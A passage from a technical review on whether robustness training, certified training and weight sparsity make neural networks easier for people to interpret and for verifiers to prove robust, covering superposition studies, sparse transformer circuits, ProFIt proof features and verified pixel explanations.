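Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. Robustness training adds features that help a network resist attacks if it has spare capacity, and removes some features if it doesn't. The growth in the ResNet-18's late layers disappeared when they narrowed the network to a quarter of its normal width, which supports this conclusion.

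The pattern has exceptions that the researchers can't explain. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, and the trend was weaker for these networks than for convolutional ones. The researchers also don't know why the largest reductions came in the first layer of the fully connected networks but in the second layer of the convolutional ones.

An increase in the number of effective features doesn't always mean more superposition, either. The published changes are relative to the ordinary network, so they don't show whether a layer had more features than neurons to begin with. A late layer that only has to separate ten classes might use far fewer features than it has channels. The number of features could then grow fourfold without forcing any of them to overlap.

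### Can both results be right?

Capacity could explain much of the disagreement. Gorton and Lewis's toy models had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and their ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes. Both tasks are demanding for the size of the network, so Bereska and colleagues' account predicts fewer features after adversarial training, which is what Gorton and Lewis report. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to distinguish, so it has more room to add features.

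The measures differ as well. Gorton and Lewis effectively ask how well a few features can describe each image. Bereska and colleagues ask how many features the layer uses across all images. The two can move in opposite directions, as in these made-up layers:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Features used across all images, equally often and equally strongly | 50 | 100 |
| Features active on any one image | 20 | 5 |
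| Effective number of features | 50 | 100 |
| Can an SAE with 8 active features describe an image fully? | no | yes |

If adversarial training turned layer A into layer B, Gorton and Lewis would measure an improvement, while Bereska and colleagues would report twice as many features. A person would probably find layer B easier to follow on any one image but would have more features to learn overall.

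The SAEs may also contribute to the difference. Bereska and colleagues penalised active features by the same fixed amount in every network, and they don't describe standardising the activations first. If adversarial training made activations smaller, the penalty would have more influence and the SAE would use fewer features, even if the network represented information in the same way. Larger activations would have the opposite effect.

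Applying both measures to the same classifiers would show which explanation matters more. If the effective number of features fell in the robust ImageNet networks and rose in the CIFAR-10 ones, capacity would be the better explanation. If it rose in the ImageNet networks even though the SAEs reconstructed their activations more accurately, the results would differ mostly because the studies measured different things. Capacity is probably at least part of the answer, because Bereska and colleagues found both increases and decreases with a single measure.

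A network can have fewer features per neuron, and so less superposition, while each neuron responds to more unrelated things and is harder to read. Bereska and colleagues tested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons so that a network can't depend on any one of them, and found that it reduced the effective number of features by up to half. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons respond to more unrelated things, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons as a backup. Robust training might have a similar effect if it also encourages backups, but these experiments don't test that.

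Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features in a network. They point out that this complicates the usual explanation, that robust networks often look more interpretable simply because they have fewer features. They suggest that robust networks may instead replace shortcuts with features closer to what people notice, or that the benefit may be limited to networks without spare capacity.

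### Do ordinary networks need untangling?

Cammarata argues that most ordinary networks aren't tangled, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as any kind of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts. If this is right, better architecture can make neurons easier to interpret without training for robustness.

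Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as natural growth from one idea to the next, but someone reading a list of the neuron's inputs could easily call it a mixture.

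Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about who wrote one of the Gospels. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Other recent work suggests the same. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description of a language model's computations in terms of neurons is as sparse as one in terms of SAE features. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Lewis, an author of that study, also co-wrote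 the 2025 paper that attributed adversarial examples to superposition.

Some evidence points the other way. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model still needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than combinations of neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about newer architectures. But many networks in verification research are also small and simple by current standards, and may have more in common with AlexNet than with a modern language model.

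Superposition could also be somewhere other than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference. If so, an attack could exploit overlap in the residual stream even if every neuron represented only one feature.

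These findings concern ordinary inputs, while robustness depends on the worst ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when they fire strongly, and that strong firings are the easiest to describe. But an attack can combine many weak effects. A neuron that fires strongly only for cars could still respond very slightly to hundreds of irrelevant patterns. It would be correct to call it a car neuron, even though an attacker could use all those patterns at once. In Gorton and Lewis's toy model, normal inputs caused little interference even in the version that was easy to attack. Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't settle the question either, because they looked at what neurons add to the output, whereas attacks depend on what can activate a neuron.

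The retrained InceptionV1, which has almost no mixed neurons, would make a good test of whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. If it is, the retrained network should be much harder to fool than the original. If the network is just as easy to fool, either something else is the main cause or the features still overlap in responses too weak for a person reading the neurons to notice. In both cases, training for robustness would do little to make the neurons easier to label, because they would already be clear. Any benefit to a person would have to come from the network learning different features.

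### From adversarial training to certified training

Certified training may not affect features in the same way as adversarial training. Training with interval bounds can remove most of the cancellation that adversarial training leaves in the weights (see the section on interval-bound training), and the resulting networks may also store features differently.

Certified training may reduce overlap more strongly. The attacks in the toy model had to share a fixed total distance among the features, whereas a verifier usually allows every input to change by ε at once. With 99 overlaps of size 0.2, one output could move by (1 + 99 × 0.2)ε, or about 21ε, before the ReLU, compared with ε if nothing overlapped. Interval bounds can't be narrower than the true range, so interval-bound training would penalise all of this movement. The easiest way to reduce that penalty might again be to stop representing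 some features.

But interval-bound training also leaves many neurons dead, so the remaining features may have fewer neurons to share. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, 80 of which never fire on any image, and the SAE finds 40 effective features. The formula that Bereska and colleagues use gives 0.4 features per neuron, which suggests no superposition. Counting only the 20 working neurons gives 2 features per neuron. A measure of superposition in certified networks should therefore exclude neurons that never fire.

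## Do networks with few weights have circuits a person can read?

Most of the methods so far are designed for verifiers, and any benefit to a person reading the network is a side effect. But researchers have also tried removing weights to make networks easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. They hoped this would discourage superposition, since a neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

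### Training with almost every weight at zero

The models are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, trained to predict the next token of Python code. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in each table to zero. The number of weights kept usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also differ from ordinary transformers in keeping only the largest quarter of their activations at many points in the network.

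Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. Each task offers two possible continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or a double quote to close a string. A node in a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search works as follows:

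1. Give every node a switch. A node that is off outputs its average over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input.
2. Train the switches to do the task well with as few nodes on as possible.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss. This is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, so the two predicted ordinary code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, whatever the target loss. The circuits are sufficient, because they do the task with every other node switched off. To test whether they are also necessary, the researchers switched off only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

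Sparser weights also led to sparser activity in the residual stream, with more values near zero and a few large ones. With the total number of weights fixed, zeroing more of them made circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main parts are two neurons and an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one.

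1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
3. A positive signal makes the model close with a double quote, and a negative one with a single quote.

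A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The complete model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake, two closing brackets where one was needed.

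A correct prediction like this is strong evidence of understanding. It is also useful for verification, because anyone trying to prove that the model always closes nested lists correctly would learn from the circuit that this is false and where to find a counterexample.

However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges, 32 of which serve other purposes. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. Some nodes also have several unrelated functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

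### What the sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest on solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency "terrible" but values the certainty that no tiny, unwanted interactions remain between neurons. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still say it is difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

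Gao and colleagues therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention or neuron layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These edits suggest that the models represent some of the same information, but not that they process it the same way.

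### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A small circuit can do a task without being what the model uses to do it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had clearly smaller circuits.

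Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita went home", the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. So pruning can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do, although it needs more nodes.

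Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the same model 100 times, using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none, as they would if they simply chose the opposite of the second person's gender. Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning, including one that classified questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

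Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Part of the problem is normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. When pruning removes most of the signals, normalisation amplifies the few that remain. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects they were less faithful. The criticism therefore applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Their bracket prediction also held in the complete model, which would be surprising if the circuit were only a product of pruning.

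How much two models' circuits appear to overlap can depend on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs, and compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero. The two seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. Groups of connections sometimes overlapped little more than chance would predict. This makes it harder to check whether circuits in sparse models can show people what to look for in dense ones, as Gao and colleagues hope.

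### Can a person explain a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided both pruning and chosen tasks. They sampled nonzero weights, deleted them one at a time, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". Each rule had to pass two checks:

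- **Recovery:** keeping the weight only where the rule applies should undo at least 75% of the damage from deleting it.
- **Inverse:** keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply should undo at most 25%.

The second check catches rules that are too broad. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens. The rule about *import* and *from* scored 100% on recovery and 0% on the inverse. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that worked on text not used to write the rule.

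| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (about 99% zeros) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (about 98% zeros) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories, same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many weights that pass reliably. Deleting one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which makes a rule harder to test, but the sparse models also did better among weights whose deletion had similar effects.

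Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test, even in the best model. Some may have failed because the rules can only describe a token and its near neighbours, not a condition such as "inside a string". The pass rates changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A rule that passes explains when a weight matters, but not what it does.

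### Adding sparsity after training

Training a sparse model from scratch may not be necessary. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a trained dense model and approximate each table of weights W as a product:

W ≈ A · B

A and B are both mostly zeros. Their product creates a new set of units between a layer's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in A and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in B. Researchers can switch off a unit like any other node.

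Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 weight tables in the attention and neuron layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sparse decompositions, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights (loss 3.44 versus 3.45), and it needed less than 1% as much training text. The two models had similarly small circuits on two of four tasks. On the other two, switching off the circuits in the model trained to be sparse made almost no difference or improved performance, so those circuits weren't necessary. The decomposed model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

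But the trained-sparse model had only about 68% of its weights at zero and no limit on activations, so this is weak evidence about the far sparser models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also mostly measured the size of circuits, not whether people could understand them. They examined six units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning. Arora and colleagues found sparse circuits among the ordinary neurons of dense models, so dense models may not need new units.

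### Why fewer connections help a verifier

A neuron with fewer connections can have a much narrower interval. If every input can change by 0.1, a neuron with 1,000 weights of 0.03 can move by 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3, while one with four weights of 0.47 can move by only about 0.19. The squared weights add up to about 0.9 for both neurons, so if the inputs vary independently, their totals vary about equally from one image to the next. If those totals are typically about 0.3 away from zero, the first neuron will be unstable for almost every image, while the second will be stable for many.

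Sparse layers also leave fewer routes between an input and an output whose effects can cancel. With dense layers and 1,000 inputs, hidden neurons and outputs each, every input-output pair is connected by 1,000 routes, one through each hidden neuron. If each hidden neuron instead connects to only four inputs and four outputs, chosen at random, there are 16,000 routes spread over a million pairs, so most connected pairs have only one.

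However, how easily a person can read a circuit depends mainly on its number of connections, while the width of interval bounds depends on the total size of the weights. One weight of 10 is a single edge to read, but it widens an interval as much as a hundred weights of 0.1. An ℓ1 penalty shrinks weights as well as removing them. Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights and use only ordinary weight decay to discourage large values, so their models could have few connections and still have wide intervals.

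The decomposition by Yan and colleagues could even make bounds looser. Interval arithmetic would have to pass through the new units, and it would not account for the fact that routes through different units may cancel. A verifier could avoid this by multiplying A and B back together, but that would usually restore a dense table.

### Verifiers have settled for less sparsity

Xiao and colleagues chose the strongest ℓ1 penalty that didn't reduce test accuracy, so they stopped well short of the loss in performance that Gao and colleagues accept. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, pruned small classifiers of digits and clothing and tested them with three verification tools. Zeroing individual weights helped only on small networks, and only when they removed a large share of the weights, such as 90%. Removing whole neurons helped all three tools. A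 verifier never has to split into cases for a neuron that has been removed, whereas one that has only lost some of its inputs may still be unstable and require a split.

Removing most of a network's weights may not make its circuits much easier for people to read. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer, retrained it, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. After pruning, the connections formed more clearly separated groups. The circuits had about three times fewer weights at 70% pruning and nine times fewer at 90%, but Zhang attributes this to pruning having removed weights throughout the network. The circuits also had slightly more nodes than those in the dense model, which already averaged about 11,000, too many for a person to read.

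Gao and colleagues counted edges, so part of their sixteenfold reduction could have the same cause. That cause probably doesn't explain all of the reduction, because Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. Zhang's networks kept far more of their weights, became sparse only after training, and had a much harder task. Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results.

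Sparse activations can also make a network easier for people to interpret, but they may make it harder to verify. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict whether that neuron would be active on a passage with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense transformer that predicted text equally well (guessing would give 50%). Circuits for individual predictions typically needed only 12 neurons. However, a verifier would also have to account for small changes to the input that could alter which eight neurons in a layer are active.

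### A missing proof

Nobody seems to have formally verified a weight-sparse transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest. It proves properties of a three-edge circuit for closing quotes, but Somani did not train the model to have sparse weights and replaced part of its attention with a small program.

Sparse weights wouldn't remove the other obstacles. Gao and colleagues' models use a smooth activation function instead of a ReLU. They also multiply activations together in attention, divide by them in normalisation, and select the largest quarter of them. All of these operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. A proof about the nine-edge string circuit also wouldn't cover the complete model, where the other 32 edges are active too. Testing every input isn't feasible either, because the models' vocabulary of 2,048 tokens allows about 4 × 10¹⁶ sequences of just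 five tokens.

A direct test would be to train a sparse and a dense transformer to the same pretraining loss, using ReLUs and no normalisation, and run the same verifier on both. If sparsity makes networks easier to verify, as it seems to make them easier for people to read, the sparse model should have both tighter bounds and smaller circuits.

Researchers could run an easier test, starting with small image classifiers like those of Xiao and colleagues, which a verifier can already handle. They could train these classifiers with different ℓ1 penalties, search for the circuit that recognizes each digit, and check whether the networks that are fastest to verify also have the smallest circuits. They should count nodes as well as edges, and compare each circuit's predictions with the full network's on new images, since a small circuit may not be the one the network uses.

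## Do the proofs about these networks rest on things a person would recognise?

Nobody seems to have run that circuit test, but one group has compared training methods by examining the proofs. An automated proof that ordinary software always finishes often contains a fact a person can read, such as that a counter gets smaller on every pass through a loop. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that robustness proofs contain nothing comparable, because they consist of limits on the values of thousands of neurons. Their method, ProFIt, reduces a proof to a few neurons and draws a picture of the pixels that affect each one.

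### Reducing a proof to a few neurons

ProFIt analyses only the second-to-last layer, whose outputs the last layer adds up to produce the scores. For a given image and perturbation region, the verifier computes an interval [l, u] for each neuron in that layer. Banerjee and colleagues call this interval a proof feature. The name is slightly confusing because a proof feature is a range of values for one neuron, not a property of the input.

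A set of proof features is sufficient if the verifier can still prove the image robust after ProFIt sets the outgoing weights of all the other neurons to zero. To find a small sufficient set, ProFIt first ranks the neurons by how much the margin between the correct label and a wrong one could change without them. An exact answer would require checking every sufficient set that contains the neuron, so ProFIt uses an upper limit:

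priority = |w| · max(|l|, |u|)

Here w is the neuron's weight in the margin. Suppose there are four neurons and the margin is 2a + b − c + 0.1d − 2.1.

| Neuron | Interval | Weight in the margin | Priority | Lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | [1, 1.5] | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| b | [0.5, 1] | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| c | [0, 0.3] | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| d | [0, 2] | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

With all four neurons, the margin is at least 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 − 2.1 = 0.1, so the image is robust. The search then works by halving:

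1. Keep the top half, a and b. The margin is at least 0.4, so the proof still works, and ProFIt discards c and d.
2. Keep the top half of what remains, which is a. The margin could now be −0.1, so the proof fails. ProFIt keeps a permanently and goes on to the rest.
3. Only b is left, and the proof fails without it, so ProFIt keeps b too.

Halving makes the search fast. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, it took about ten checks on average.

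In this example, c counts against the correct label, so discarding it made the proof easier and raised the lowest margin from 0.1 to 0.4. A sufficient set can therefore leave out evidence for the wrong label, and the short proof is about a slightly different network. Someone who wanted to know why the original network is robust would also need to see that evidence.

### What the pictures showed

ProFIt draws a picture for a neuron by taking the midpoint of the neuron's interval and calculating how quickly it moves as each pixel's allowed range grows. It can do this because many incomplete verifiers compute their limits with formulas that have gradients. The picture looks like a saliency map, but it describes one neuron over a whole region of images instead of one prediction.

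Banerjee and colleagues used small convolutional networks that other groups had already trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and tried to prove robustness for the first 500 test images of each dataset. They compared four kinds of training:

- standard training
- adversarial training
- certified training with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter ones
- COLT, which combines adversarial and certified training

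Banerjee and colleagues then looked at the picture for the highest-priority neuron. In standard networks, it highlighted parts of the object but also many background pixels. Adversarial training removed some of the background. Certified training removed most of it, but also removed some meaningful parts of the digit or object. They thought the pictures for combined training were best, with the background gone and the relevant parts of the object still visible.

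The strength of robustness training may matter as much as the method. When Banerjee and colleagues compared MNIST networks trained with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the pictures for the larger ε left out more pixels. They also tried SABR, which trains on small boxes around adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-10, the picture highlighted meaningful parts of the object without the background. On MNIST, it didn't match anything a person would pick out, possibly because the training had constrained the network too much. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that robustness training makes gradients look more like pictures only up to a point.

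### Can the pictures be trusted?

The choice of verifier makes little difference to which neuron ranks highest. Banerjee and colleagues compared pairs of verifiers on images that both could prove robust, and the highest-priority neuron was the same in more than 95% of cases. This is partly because a neuron's priority depends on the network's last-layer weights, which don't change with the verifier. Agreement was lower further down the ranking. For the certified MNIST network at ε = 0.1, two verifiers chose the same top neuron in 97% of cases but the same top ten in 80%.

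The formula for the pictures is a bigger concern, because it can miss a pixel that a neuron depends on. If a neuron outputs 2x and the pixel x is 0.5, its interval is [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε], and the midpoint stays at 1 as ε grows. Taken literally, the formula gives this pixel no importance, even though the neuron depends on nothing else. The midpoint moves only when a ReLU cuts off part of the interval. Certified training makes many neurons stable, so the pictures for certified networks could be emptier for that reason alone.

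The main finding probably doesn't depend on this formula, though. In the first version of the study, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) instead averaged a neuron's ordinary gradient over 100 random images from the region. They described the same differences between training methods, using a partly different set of networks.

But a standard network's gradient can be noisy even when the network uses the right part of the image, as the section on Lipschitz limits explained. The cleaner pictures for robust networks may therefore come partly from smoother gradients. A large gradient at a pixel also shows only that changing the pixel would change the neuron's activation. A robustness proof has to hold despite such changes, so it is misleading to say that the proof relies on that pixel.

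Banerjee and colleagues also counted every background pixel as spurious, which is questionable for digits. The empty area on the left of a 3 helps distinguish it from an 8. A network that ignored the background would lose this evidence, so removing background pixels from the picture isn't always an improvement.

The networks had different architectures, and Banerjee and colleagues did not match them for accuracy. To check whether architecture explained the differences, they compared standard, certified and combined training on MNIST using a single architecture, and saw the same pattern. That check did not include adversarial training or CIFAR-10. In all these comparisons, they judged example pictures by eye and studied only one layer.

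BlockMNIST would allow a more objective test because it places each digit beside a meaningless block, so nobody would have to decide which pixels look meaningful. Researchers could train networks on it with each method, match them for accuracy, and measure how much of each picture falls on the block. The images are simple enough for current verifiers.

### Certified training doesn't always give shorter proofs

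Banerjee and colleagues treat a small sufficient set as easier to interpret because a person has fewer neurons to examine. The table shows the average size of the set, with the number of images proved robust (out of 500) in brackets.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.02 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 (459) | not tested | 11.12 (277) | not tested |
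| Adversarial | 6.02 (415) | 3.29 (191) | 9.74 (298) | 6.19 (173) |
| Combined | 3.46 (480) | 3.16 (281) | 9.03 (267) | 7.76 (229) |
| Certified | 6.16 (482) | 6.23 (473) | 5.30 (265) | 5.10 (206) |

On CIFAR-10, proofs for the certified network used about half as many neurons as proofs for the standard one, but on MNIST they used three times as many. The standard MNIST network had the shortest proofs of all, yet its pictures included much more background than the certified network's. So a short proof doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise what its neurons respond to.

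The averages cover only images that the verifier could prove robust, which can make a network look simpler than it is. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.1 reduced the average set from 6.02 neurons to 3.29. The images with complicated proofs had probably dropped out, since the number of proofs also fell from 415 to 191 and a harder property shouldn't need a simpler proof. The certified network lost only nine proofs, and its average barely changed.

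The order also depends on which networks are compared. In the 2023 version, which used a different verifier and MNIST networks trained with a larger ε, proofs needed more neurons after combined training than after certified training (7.37 against 5.84). That version also gave medians, which were lower than the averages. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the average was 10.38 but the median was 7, so a minority of long proofs raised the average.

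Dead neurons may explain why the certified CIFAR-10 network did well. As a baseline, Banerjee and colleagues ran the same search with the neurons in random order, without counting any neuron whose limits were both zero. The standard network needed 30.36 neurons on average, while the certified one needed 7.96 of the 256 in its layer. A random order should produce such a small set only if few neurons matter, so most of the 256 were probably off around any given image, as tends to happen with interval-bound training.

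On MNIST, the certified network also needed fewer neurons than the standard one when neurons were taken in random order (9.51 against 20.31), but more when ProFIt ranked them. It seems that the standard network concentrates its evidence in about two neurons out of many, while the certified network spreads it across most of its few active neurons.

Even a set of two neurons is only the last step of a proof. The verifier still has to compute those neurons' intervals from the pixels through every earlier layer, and ProFIt does not shorten that computation. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that the complete proofs some verifiers write out for another program to check tend to be extremely large. Its method removes steps that the final result doesn't need, but is meant to make proofs easier for programs to store and check.

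### Which pixels have to stay fixed?

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines more exactly what it means for a proof to depend on certain pixels. A verified explanation is a set of pixels that, if they stay fixed, guarantee the label however the other pixels vary within ε. In its simplest form, the method goes through the pixels one by one, starting with those that seem to matter least. It frees a pixel if the verifier can prove that the label stays the same when that pixel and all those already freed vary together. The pixels that remain fixed are the explanation.

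Adversarial training made these explanations smaller for an MNIST network that Wu and colleagues tested. But Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, points out that the same network was provably robust on more than half of the images, even with every pixel free. For those images the explanation is empty, because no pixel has to stay fixed. This is a perfect robustness result, but it doesn't help a person understand why the network chose the label.

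Durand compared training methods on CIFAR-10 while tracking this problem, and noted that researchers have said little about how training affects such explanations. The table shows results for changes of up to 4/255. An explanation counts as non-trivial if the verifier could free at least one pixel and an attack could change the label when every pixel was free.

| Training (ε used in training) | Test accuracy | Average pixels freed, out of 1,024 | Non-trivial explanations, out of 300 |
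|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.31% | 20 | 299 |
| Adversarial (1/255) | 88.82% | 112 | 183 |
| Adversarial (4/255) | 82.67% | 234 | 120 |
| Certified (0.25/255) | 88.14% | 241 | 257 |
| Certified (0.5/255) | 87.19% | 326 | 224 |
| Certified on some pixels only (2/255) | 88.87% | 140 | 294 |

At about 88% accuracy, mild certified training freed more than twice as many pixels as adversarial training and left more images with a non-trivial explanation. This is some of the best evidence that certified training can simplify an explanation without making the network much less accurate. But even the best network freed only about a third of the pixels, and a person learns little from being told that the other two-thirds may matter.

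Some of the improvement may also reflect easier proofs rather than less dependence on the pixels. Durand used an incomplete verifier, which might have left a pixel fixed because it couldn't prove that the pixel was irrelevant. On a simple MNIST network, a complete verifier freed 619 of the 784 pixels on average, while an incomplete one freed only 462. Certified training tightens the bounds, so an incomplete verifier would free more pixels even if the network still used the same parts of the image.

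The result also depends on the order in which the method tries the pixels. On the certified CIFAR-10 network where the method freed 326 pixels, it freed only 178 when it tried them in a different order. An image can have many valid explanations, and a person shown one could easily mistake it for the only set of pixels that matters.

The last row of the table shows Durand's attempt to avoid empty explanations. The method applies certified training only to the 5% of pixels with the smallest gradients, so the network becomes robust to changes in pixels it barely uses but can still react to the rest. Almost every image then had a non-trivial explanation, although the verifier freed fewer pixels than with ordinary certified training. But on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a version covering 20% of the pixels freed 684 of 4,096 pixels with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 465 for the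 stronger of two ordinary certified networks. It was also slightly more accurate.

Durand counted the fixed pixels but did not test whether a person would choose the same ones. A network could need only a few fixed pixels, and those could be scattered across the background.

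## Can a network be provable and still unreadable?

The last section described an MNIST network that was provably robust on more than half of its images, so the explanations for those images were empty. A network can therefore pass the verifier's test even when there is nothing for a person to read. This can also happen in other ways, some of which matter more for the networks people train in practice.

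### Almost any function can have tight bounds

Tight interval bounds don't guarantee that a network computes a simple function. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper interval bounds on every box of inputs are within δ of the lowest and highest values that f takes there. A box can be a single point, so the network's outputs are also within δ of f.

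The proof builds the network as follows:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its lowest value plus the sum of its slices.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 from one grid point to the next.
3. For each slice, find the blocks of the grid on which f lies above the slice. Build a "bump" for each block, which is a small network that outputs 1 on the block and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
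4. Add up the bumps for each slice, cap the total at 1, and multiply it by δ/2.

The cap keeps the bounds tight. If f lies well above a slice on a box, at least one bump is exactly 1, so the capped total is exactly 1 no matter how loose the other bumps' intervals are. If f lies well below the slice, every bump is 0. Only the slices near f's lowest and highest values on the box can add error, and each adds at most δ/2.

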